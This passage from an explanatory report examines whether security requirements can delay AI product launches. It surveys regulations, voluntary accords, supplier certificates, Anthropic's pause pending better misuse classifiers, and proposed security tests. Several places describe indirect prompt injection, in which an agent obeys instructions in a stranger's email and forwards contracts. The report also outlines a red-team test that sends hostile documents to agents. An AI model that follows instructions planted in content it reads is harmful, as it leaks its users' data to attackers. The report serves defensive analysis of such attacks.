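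The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, involves outside checks. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. A critical finding could embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the company could still release it. These evaluators examine a model's developer, not the many firms that build on the model.

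#### Buyers and insurers

Customers can refuse an unsafe product without waiting for a law. In the British survey, the share of large businesses that require their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Some organisations told interviewers that they needed Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, to get affordable insurance.

These certificates mostly don't test the protections that LLM applications need. Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates, so a firm could pass even if its assistant forwards contracts to strangers. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a supplier's certificates and its agent's defences other than monitoring. They suggest that buyers insist on documented and tested sandboxing instead. A large customer could delay a sale immediately by requiring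 this, but the requirement would not affect tools that employees install themselves.

| Source of pressure | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly suppliers of listed uses, such as hiring | Start in December 2027 | Yes, though most suppliers assess themselves |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Anyone who adopts it | Voluntary | Only if a law or contract requires it |
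| US work on agent security | Nobody is bound | Advisory | No |
| White House accord | Companies that develop AI models | Voluntary | Only if a company acts on what evaluators find |
| Buyers and insurers | Firms that want the contract or policy | More demands for certificates, few of them about agents | Yes, if they ask for the right protections |

### A release that did wait

Anthropic has shown that a supplier can hold back a product it could sell. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These programs detect when a user is trying to get dangerous help from the model, for example with a cyberattack. Anthropic had found them "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that the company limited its own staff's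 use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly.

The pause concerns misuse, which is a different risk from prompt injection. A misuse classifier protects the public from a malicious user, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Forwarding a contract is a normal request, so a classifier that detects requests for help with weapons or hacking would be unlikely to block it. A model could pass Anthropic's test for misuse and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

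Claude for Chrome is a smaller but closer precedent, because Anthropic tied its wider release partly to better resistance to prompt injection. But Anthropic itself set the standard and judged whether the product met it.

Waiting is also easier for Anthropic than for most deployers. One decision by Anthropic covers all its customers, who can keep using its existing models in the meantime. A law firm that delays its email assistant protects only its own clients and may lose work to a firm that didn't delay. Amodei hopes that careful companies will push their rivals to copy them. But he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and asks for legislation that includes testing and auditing.

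### What would show that security can set the pace

The clearest evidence that suppliers will wait for security would be a product that missed its launch date because it failed a security test. Before the test, the supplier would have to publish the highest attack success rate it would accept, the number of attempts allowed and the names of the outside testers. It would also have to keep waiting after a competitor released something similar. If suppliers raised the acceptable rate whenever a product failed, their launch schedules would still determine when products were released.

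The next British survey will give an early indication of whether deployers are applying the known protections. If every firm that planned to introduce security practices for AI within a year did so, the share with such practices would rise from 24% to 62%. The IBM study gives some reason to doubt that they will, since the share of organisations still working on an AI policy rose from 22% to 33% while the share that had finished one fell. The British survey would be more informative if it also covered whether the firm has a list of its agents, whether each agent can reach only what its task needs, and whether the firm has ever postponed or cancelled an AI project because of a security review.

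Researchers could check suppliers' defaults by buying 100 agents, leaving the settings unchanged and sending each one the same range of hostile documents, revised over many attempts. That would produce the figure that the Tech Times headline seemed to give. If most agents limited the harm from the attacks by default, security would depend far less on whether each customer added its own protections.
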